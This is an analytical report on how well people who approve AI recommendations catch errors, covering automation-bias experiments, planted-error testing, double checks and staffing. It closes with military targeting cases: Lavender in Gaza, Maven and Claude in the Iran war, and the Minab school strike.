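Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds that included AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

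They also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. This probably overstates how much either group distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues say they looked only at rounds where the AI contradicted the first answer, but their cadet figures cover 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 of conditions with AI advice ≈ 524

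The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but other explanations are possible. They were better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background but acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, which is very different from approving a strike.

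*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, mixed with genuine matches. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the algorithms' loosest security setting and 21% at the strictest. A strict setting lets through only the false matches that look most alike, so the remaining errors are harder for people to spot.

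A stricter threshold can still be worthwhile. If it cut the false alerts at a railway station from 100 to 10, operators with these error rates would wrongly confirm about two people instead of eight or nine. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, although Edakoth and colleagues had chosen pairs with low similarity scores. Real operators might well do worse than the volunteers, who had passport-quality photographs, no time limit and no similarity score to sway them.

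There is much less evidence on caseworkers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in the American food-benefit programme. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulation, but a benefits agency would have to measure how often its own caseworkers correct flagged errors before relying on any of them.

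### What training can achieve

The broadest training proposal is general AI literacy, a basic grasp of how AI works and where it goes wrong. System-specific instruction covers the faults of the software the approver will use. The White House's M-25-21 memorandum requires this instruction for operators of high-impact systems. Sterz and colleagues would also have people practise on outputs known to be wrong.

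Military proposals add teaching at officer academies and staff colleges, as well as specialist courses. Kahn and colleagues describe a West Point programme that teaches all cadets about AI, from basic concepts to practical use. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission that the whole force needs more AI education, with specialised training for staff who work with targeting and intelligence systems. According to Military Times, his reason was that statistical AI fails differently from ordinary software, since a small change in the input can produce a very different output. That is a good argument for specialist courses but not evidence that they work.

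Training in general AI literacy has been tested most directly, and the result is discouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

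Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians looked at the advice, so the loss might have been larger still if all of them had.

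The trial shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training did not make the physicians immune to AI errors. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, has the same limit because it also gave everyone the training.

Medical students had a similar difficulty in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. An approver's belief that they used the software well is therefore poor evidence that they did.

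Having people practise on wrong outputs looks more promising, although the evidence is old and limited. In a 2008 laboratory study with 24 participants, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey exposed some of them to rare failures of a decision aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but this did not fully stop them from following it when it was wrong.

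Training in the task itself can also help. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which novices matched unfamiliar faces more accurately after learning to compare specific features. Professional knowledge helps too, but people who have it still make many errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for members of the public.

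It is unclear how long these effects last. Most of the experiments test people in a single session, often soon after the training, while they know they are being studied. A police superintendent or targeting officer may face a decisive AI error 18 months after the course, having seen hundreds of correct recommendations. Until someone tests approvers after such a gap, an agency has no good basis for making a certificate valid for three years instead of one.

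### Testing approvers with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer took a course and has a stop button, or researchers can test empirically whether the overseer detects bad outputs and overrides them correctly. Langer and colleagues warn that empirical tests are expensive and that their results may not carry over to other settings.

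An agency can test candidates fairly cheaply by planting errors in old cases, as IPCO could do with warrant applications. Most of the recommendations should be correct, because otherwise a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. The agency also needs to limit how many correct recommendations a candidate may reject.

An experiment on AI reviewers shows why the choice of errors matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. People may have the same weakness, since missing information is hard to notice. A test for insurance doctors should therefore include files with missing therapy notes as well as files with visible mistakes. Litvak cautions that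 nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Agencies can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that appeals or investigations have already exposed.

To set a standard, an agency can start from the error rate it is willing to accept:

required catch rate = 1 − (acceptable error rate after review ÷ error rate before review)

If software is wrong in 5% of cases and the agency can accept 1%, approvers must catch 80% of the errors. The harder question is how many planted errors it takes to measure one person's catch rate. Suppose the agency wants to pass people who catch 90% of errors and fail those who catch 70%. If all the errors are equally hard to spot, the chances are as follows:

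| Planted errors | Errors the candidate must catch | Chance that a 90% detector passes | Chance that a 70% detector passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 11% |
| 41 | 34 | 95% | 5% |
| 41 | 36 | 78% | 1% |

Keeping both kinds of mistake near 5% takes about 40 planted errors. With three, as in the Pakistani trial, a person who detects 70% of errors would catch all of them about a third of the time. Three errors per person are enough to compare two groups of physicians, but not to license an individual.

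The pass mark should depend on how much harm a bad approver could do. For air strikes, requiring candidates to catch 36 of the 41 errors would make sense, even though more than a fifth of good candidates would fail at the first attempt. An insurer with too few doctors might prefer 34. The agency should also limit retakes, because a candidate who catches only 70% of errors has about a 13% chance of reaching 34 at least once in three attempts.

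People expect to find errors in an exam but may not expect them during routine work. The agency could therefore also plant errors in live work, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them. If an approver reviews 100 files a week and two contain planted errors, the agency would need about 20 weeks to collect 41 results. This is slow, but it measures the approver under normal conditions.

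### Losing skills, and keeping up with new models

An approver who nearly always sees the AI's answer first gets little practice at deciding without it. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes loss of skill as a long-term risk for doctors who rely on decision support, because they have fewer chances to exercise their own judgement. Much of the concern rests on opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, for example, warns that trainees may stop generating their own diagnoses, based partly on viewpoint articles and surveys.

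Some direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Still, a decline of this size in a routine skill should worry any agency that expects its approvers to take over when the software fails.

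The obvious remedy is regular practice without the software. A benefits agency could hide the software's recommendation from caseworkers in one file in ten, then compare their decisions with it. The Senate's defence bill includes similar tests of whether operators can identify targets by hand. Unaided cases take longer and may contain more mistakes, so the agency should choose cases where it can correct a mistake before it harms anyone.

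A new model can also make an approver's skills less useful, even if it is as accurate as the old one. Edakoth and colleagues tested four algorithms with comparable accuracy, but the share of false matches that reviewers wrongly accepted varied nearly twofold from one algorithm to another. If a police force changes supplier, its operators could therefore miss many more false matches, even though the advertised error rate is unchanged. Someone who passed a planted-error test on the old software might fail it on the new software.

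Langer and colleagues do not say how often to repeat such tests after an update. Fully testing every approver would be a heavy burden if the model changed every month. An agency with 40 approvers could begin by giving each one five planted errors from the new model. The 200 results would show the group's catch rate to within about five percentage points. If the rate had clearly fallen, the agency could stop using the new version until it had retrained and retested each approver.

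### Better people or better systems?

Some researchers think agencies should focus less on training approvers and more on the system and screen they use. The best evidence for this comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. Each physician reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three of them the advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice's reliability.

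Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the drop in physicians' scores that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and may not be comparable. A traffic light is much cheaper than 20 hours of a doctor's time, but it may work less well in practice because the researchers planted the errors. An inserted error can easily differ from other models' answers, but if all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green.

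Some simpler measures also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a forced pause reduced over-reliance and improved decisions when users trusted the AI highly. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not improve decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on the AI more appropriately when they could see its confidence level, but written explanations of its reasoning made little difference.

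However, design can also backfire. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, reports that such measures have had mixed results overall and that explanations have often increased over-reliance. The sources in the dermatology experiment helped physicians accept right answers but also made wrong ones more convincing.

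The design of the job matters as well as the design of the screen. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could use what they knew of the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. A targeting cell could divide its files similarly, provided someone also checks a sample of those that look easy.

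On present evidence, an agency with a limited budget should probably improve the system before training. The traffic-light trial found a gain among people who already had training, and no comparable trial has measured how much the training itself adds. But a warning helps only if the approver knows the field well enough to act on it.

An agency could find out what works for its own staff by randomly assigning approvers to receive the training, the warnings, both or neither. It could then give all four groups the same planted errors after a week and again after six months.

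## When does a second approver help?

If one approver misses many of an AI system's errors, an agency can ask a second person to check the same output. European lawmakers have applied this idea to face matching. The second person may catch most of the errors the first missed or almost none, depending largely on whether the two tend to overlook the same ones.

### Two rules that require two people

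Under the two-person rule for American nuclear weapons, nobody can complete a dangerous act alone. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to set up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, training for the task, and the ability to spot a wrong act promptly. Each must act at once to stop any mistake they see the other make. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard at the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. A unit can depart from the rule in a real emergency but not in an exercise.

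A second approver helps prevent sabotage and procedural slips, because a trained colleague can see them happen, but does much less to prevent bad judgement. Under Department of Defense policy, only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the two officers in a missile crew check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Officials who approve AI-enabled actions are more likely to believe a wrong output than to commit sabotage, and a colleague watching them may well believe it too.

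Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act addresses the risk that an official acts on a mistaken belief. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one has not yet taken effect.

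The article does not forbid the second person to see the first one's answer, although "separately" suggests two judgements. A recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic log entries may be enough to record the two checks. The Commission's 2021 draft called for logs of both people's identities, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Such a log can prove that two people clicked "confirm", but not that the second one looked at the faces before looking at the score.

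The requirement also has a large exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt the police at the invented railway station, even though a false match there can lead to an arrest. Lawmakers might reasonably do so for live alerts, since the man with the rucksack may be gone in a minute and the officers can ask his name. The case for an exemption is much weaker when a detective runs a shop's recording through a database and has time to ask a colleague. The Act requires no outside permission for that first identification, so with an exemption the police could act on one person's opinion.

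### What the second person adds, and what it costs

Suppose each approver misses a wrong output with probability m, and their misses have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's misses reveal nothing about the other's, while 1 means that they always miss the same outputs. Then:

probability that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each approver scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of each score is m(1 − m), and the covariance is the probability that both miss, minus m². Correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and solving for the probability that both miss gives the formula.

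If each approver misses 30% of wrong outputs, both will miss the same wrong output 9% of the time when their misses are uncorrelated, and 19.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, both miss it 30% of the time, the same rate as one approver alone.

Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and each approver also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 good ones. If either approver can veto a proposal and their rejections are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the good ones. The table uses the same r for both kinds of mistake.

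| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrong proposals approved, of 100 | Good proposals rejected, of 900 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One approver | 30 | 45 |
| Two, either can veto, r = 0 | 9 | 88 |
| Two, either can veto, r = 0.5 | 19.5 | 66 |
| Two, with a third to settle disagreements, all independent | 22 | 7 |

An independent second approver with a veto stops another 21 wrong proposals but also blocks another 43 good ones, or about two good proposals for each wrong one. At r = 0.5, both numbers halve and the ratio stays the same, but the agency still pays the second approver a full salary.

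As the software improves, a second approver rejects more good proposals for each bad one stopped. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, an independent second approver would stop about two of them and reject another 47 good ones. That could still be worthwhile for air strikes but would be hard to defend for urgent surgery.

Bringing in a third person leads to the fewest mistakes overall, about 28 compared with 75 for a single approver, but that person would have to decide around 128 cases. This arrangement also lets through more than twice as many wrong proposals as two independent approvers with vetoes. A benefits agency might still prefer the third person, because wrongly paying and wrongly refusing a claim both do harm, while the veto looks better for a strike on a house.

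### Why two people miss the same error

Two approvers can miss the same errors even if they never confer. In the earlier insurance example, a doctor who knew nothing about the software caught 60 of its 100 errors but none of the 30 that came from missing therapy notes. If a second such doctor also reviewed the cases, and chance determined which 10 of the other 70 errors each doctor missed, the pair would catch about 69 of the 100. Both would miss the 30 errors from missing notes, so their misses would have a correlation of 0.64.

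The clerk trained in the software's faults caught only 35 errors alone, but a doctor and that clerk would together catch about 86, so the clerk is the better partner for the doctor despite being the weaker reviewer. Similarly, a second commander who read the same two-page summary would probably also have approved the air strike, because the summary didn't give the date of the last link between the phones and the officers.

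Approvers also influence each other. Much of the best evidence comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, found another 82, but recalled 612 more women for tests to do so.

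*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see this and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had found nothing, seeing that decision made no difference. The asymmetry matters for AI approvers because the first person to sign off on a target or face match, like a reader who recalls a woman, is asserting that something is there.

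The effect on patients was less clear. Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers. But the first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, even though they had no earlier decision to see, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch programme in which nobody settled disagreements between readers. Double reading there detected 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision and 76% when they could, though hiding it also led to more biopsies of harmless growths.

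Rank and experience add to the pressure to agree. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 Scottish screenings and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. Agreement had no measurable effect on how many cancers the service found, but the data excluded cancers that appeared between screenings, as many missed cancers would. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, write that junior hospital nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation of a drug. A captain reviewing a strike file that a colonel has already signed is under at least as much pressure.

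### Double checks that are not double

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines, with little proof that it works. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found only three of good quality. One of those linked double checks to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule.

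Part of the explanation is that nurses rarely check independently. One Sydney children's hospital told nurses not to reveal the drug or dose to the colleague checking it. Observers there watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required a double check, and only 36 received an independent one. For 3,296, one nurse gave the other at least some of the answer. These checks, which took more than six minutes each on average, had no detectable effect on errors. Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to do an optional check, perhaps because they asked for help when unsure.

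*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes the second check on children's wards as "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating it for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An analyst could use the same reasoning to skip rechecking who holds two phones, and miss that they changed hands on Thursday.

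Independent checks have done better in simulations, where researchers can plant the errors. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned pairs of nurses to check medicines together or singly. Double-checking helped, but 14 of the 21 pairs who did it still missed a planted dosing error, compared with 20 of the 22 pairs who checked singly.

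In another simulation, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, single checks caught 66.3% of planted errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. For these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.49. If the correlation had been 0, the pairs would have caught 89%. Among experienced nurses, the share caught rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop small enough to be chance.

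If that last fall was real, shared blind spots cannot explain it, because even at r = 1 a pair does as well as one person. The nurses must have checked less carefully when they knew someone else would check too, which psychologists call social loafing. The less experienced nurses did catch 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

People also tend to check less when they share the job of supervising a machine. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), some participants monitored an automated system alone and others had a partner. Those who expected only the team to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two partners did no better than one person. But participants who expected feedback on their own performance found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams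 did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar experiment in which just hearing that a crewmate was also monitoring made people check less.

An agency that adds a second approver should score each approver separately. If it only records whether the pair reached the right decision, each has a reason to leave the work to the other.

### Two people looking at faces

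Article 14(5) covers face matching, which people do badly even with good photographs and plenty of time. Experience does not guarantee skill. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs and did no better than students.

Pooling people's answers helps somewhat. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) asked people to judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times, a week apart, then used a computer to average different people's answers. The column for different faces is most relevant to false matches.

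| Who decides | All pairs correct | Pairs showing different people correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person, first attempt | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Two people, averaged | 84.3% | 81.5% |
| Three people, averaged | 88.5% | 84.8% |

Two people still accepted nearly one false match in five. The AI Act's rule is stricter than averaging because one doubter can stop the action, so it should let through fewer false matches but reject more genuine ones. Carragher and Hancock also averaged each person's first and second answers, which raised accuracy to 81.8%. A police station with only one operator on duty could benefit a little from having that operator look again later, though a colleague would be better.

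Discussion can also help. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students judge faces alone and then in pairs who had to agree on an answer. In the easier test, pairs scored 93.9%, not significantly more than the 90.6% that the better member of each pair had scored alone. In a harder test, pairs scored 86.7%, compared with 80.6% for the better member alone, so even the stronger partner gained. These results may not apply when one approver outranks the other or has already signed, since neither was true of the students. Dowsett and Burton also cite older experiments in which people went along with a group's answer against their own judgement.

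A sensible procedure would have both people record an answer before discussing it. This keeps their judgements separate, and the discussion can still bring out something only one of them noticed. The procedure would take an operator at the railway station perhaps half a minute per alert, which is manageable with six alerts a day.

### Choosing the second approver

The easiest way to reduce correlation is to hide the first approver's decision, name and rank from the second approver. Where possible, the agency should also hide the software's score until the second approver has recorded a view. English screening software already hides the earlier reader's opinion by showing the word "Entered" in its place. Britain's double lock does not hide the first decision, since the judge reviews one that a minister has already made. It has to rely on the judge's legal training and independence to make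 the second opinion different.

To catch an omission in the file, the second approver needs different evidence or different training; hiding the first approver's answer doesn't help with this. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* cites research from other fields in which combining judgements helped most when people used different strategies. For the house with the second-hand phones, the second approver could be an officer who never sees the ranking and is asked only who lives there now. Another general reading the same summary would add little, so proposals for a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes should be judged on whether that authority would have different evidence or training.

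Agencies can also measure the correlation. Suppose two approvers each miss 12 of 40 planted errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss three or four. If they both miss eight, r is about 0.5, and the agency might do better to replace one of them with someone from another department than to retrain both. Forty errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the agency should combine the results of many pairs.

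Finally, a second check should be rare enough that people can do it properly. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip checks when they are busy, interrupted or have no colleague free, and they recommend reserving the requirement for higher-risk situations and providing the staff for it. If an army required two signatures on each of 1,000 strikes in a day, both approvers would probably rush their reviews. It could instead require a second, separate review only for strikes on houses, strikes based on old evidence and strikes on targets that nobody has seen in person.

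## How much time and information does an approver need?

An agency can work out how many approvers it needs from the number of proposals and the time each review takes:

approvers needed = proposals per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes in a shift

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and approvers work eight-hour shifts without a break.

| Time per proposal | Total review time per day | Approvers needed |
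|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 90 seconds | 25 hours | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 42 |

If the force has only one approver and won't reduce the number of strikes, reviews will shrink to less than half a minute, even if its rules require care. Real staffing needs are higher than they would be if proposals arrived evenly. If half of them come in the four hours before dawn, the force needs 42 people on duty at once to give each proposal 20 minutes.

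The 86 seconds between American strikes on the first day of the Iran war would be the review time for each strike only if one person decided on every strike in turn and nobody had looked at the targets beforehand. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, treats this interval as the time available for each decision. If 40 people on duty around the clock divided the strikes among them, each strike could get nearly an hour. The Pentagon has not published how many people approved strikes on Iran or how long they spent on each one.

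### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to look for members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers described how it worked. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to the Utrecht University blog Intimacies of Remote Warfare. In an extract published by Longreads (*Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza*, 2024), one officer said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man.

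*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) explains why operators checked that a target was male. Lavender reportedly gave most residents a score from 1 to 100 and proposed everyone above a threshold as a target. The army knew of no female operatives in the two groups, so operators treated any woman on the list as a mistake. The check could not catch the mistake if the software had marked a man because he often phoned a cousin in Hamas. Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%, which would be 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Spending ten minutes instead of 20 seconds confirming that a target is male would catch no more of these errors.

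The Israel Defense Forces deny this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and says that analysts may not identify a target from it alone. An authorised intelligence officer must approve each target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, and someone must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. Similar rules apply to Habsora, also called the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets.

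*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) argues that the IDF's and the officers' accounts may both be largely true, because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. Elliott thought the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. But according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, the IDF called the article's figures "baseless in fact".

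Elliott also points to the pace of the bombing. The IDF announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. With perhaps ten military lawyers on duty at any time, Elliott finds it implausible that they reviewed the targets diligently. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, since they would give each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target. The calculation also relies on guesswork, and staff had probably validated some targets before the war.

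A former military lawyer replied to Elliott that lawyers don't have to review every file. The same lawyer had reviewed thousands, and had several times raised concerns that prevented a strike from mistakenly killing or injuring civilians. That is a good reason to have lawyers review as many files as they can.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but the IDF might be able to. If its software records when analysts open a file, which sources they consult and when they approve the target, the IDF could publish typical review times. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried checks, if they happened, probably resulted from automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce many targets. A minimum review time would not remove these causes, and a tired analyst with a quota could still leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

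### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff managed targets with the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

There is good evidence that Maven helped propose targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* adds that Maven helped American forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day as they could have before they had it.

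The evidence on Claude, Anthropic's language model, comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites CNN's sources, who also said that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of Maven and that people often misunderstand its role. Claude therefore probably helped to propose targets, but it isn't publicly known which proposals depended on it or how many of them commanders rejected.

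Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Nothing in the public reporting contradicts this, but how much those humans knew remains unclear. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional commission in September, according to Military Times.

### The school in Minab

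On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most casualty figures come from Iranian officials. The local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, mostly children. In September, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* noted that there was still no final count. A Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that month put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

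Officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg about a series of missed chances to prevent the strike. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and play markings on the ground in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

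Staff entered the site into Maven under its old label, and it became one of the recommended first-day targets. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, but staff using Maven did much of this work in several minutes. The command's civilian-harm team did not review the site. The Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve it.

These officials say AI played a part, because some staff relied on it too much. They expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date intelligence, though it's unclear why. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude mistook a school for a base, since the wrong label was already in the records. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. That may be true, but software that works as designed can still mislead staff who think it performs a check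 that it doesn't. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target, which has already found some.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not adequately verify it. Bloomberg's sources stressed the old label instead. Both the inadequate verification and the label may have contributed, but confirming this would require the Pentagon's report. The US State Department rejected the mission's findings.

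Officials planned to hold back the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In late November the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to a summary of an Atlantic article in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

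If Bloomberg's account is right, more time for the final approver would probably not have saved the school, because the file listed it as a military site. An approver could have spent 20 minutes on that file and found little reason to object, but with a recent satellite image they might have asked within two minutes why a naval base had play markings. The approver's summary should therefore give the date of the latest image and any doubts recorded in other databases.

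Approvers also need information unrelated to whether the target is lawful. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also holding secret ceasefire talks. An approver who doesn't know about the talks could wreck them with a strike that complies with every rule. Under British doctrine, a policy adviser considers whether the force should strike, while a legal adviser considers whether it legally may.

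### Five procedures for a 90-second decision

In a hypothetical case from an article on The Cove, an Australian commander receives an AI recommendation at 2.47 am. An ally supplied the software, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have studied the target's movements for 16 hours. The software's confidence is 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer gets 30 of them. Published Australian doctrine sets no standard for such a case, so the commander has to invent a procedure and asks the legal officer whether they are following the ally's standard or their own.

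The article offers five draft procedures for units to try. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the legal officer's 30 seconds, which are part of the scenario.

| Draft procedure | How it works | Time used |
|---|---|---:|
| Spoken confirmation | The operator states the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each one | 20 seconds |
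| Flags for suspect data | Staff mark recommendations that come from a partner, a recently updated model or data of unknown origin | 5 seconds |
| Second authority | Another officer must agree if expected harm is above a threshold or a partner made the recommendation | At least 30 seconds |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer works through five set questions | 30 seconds |
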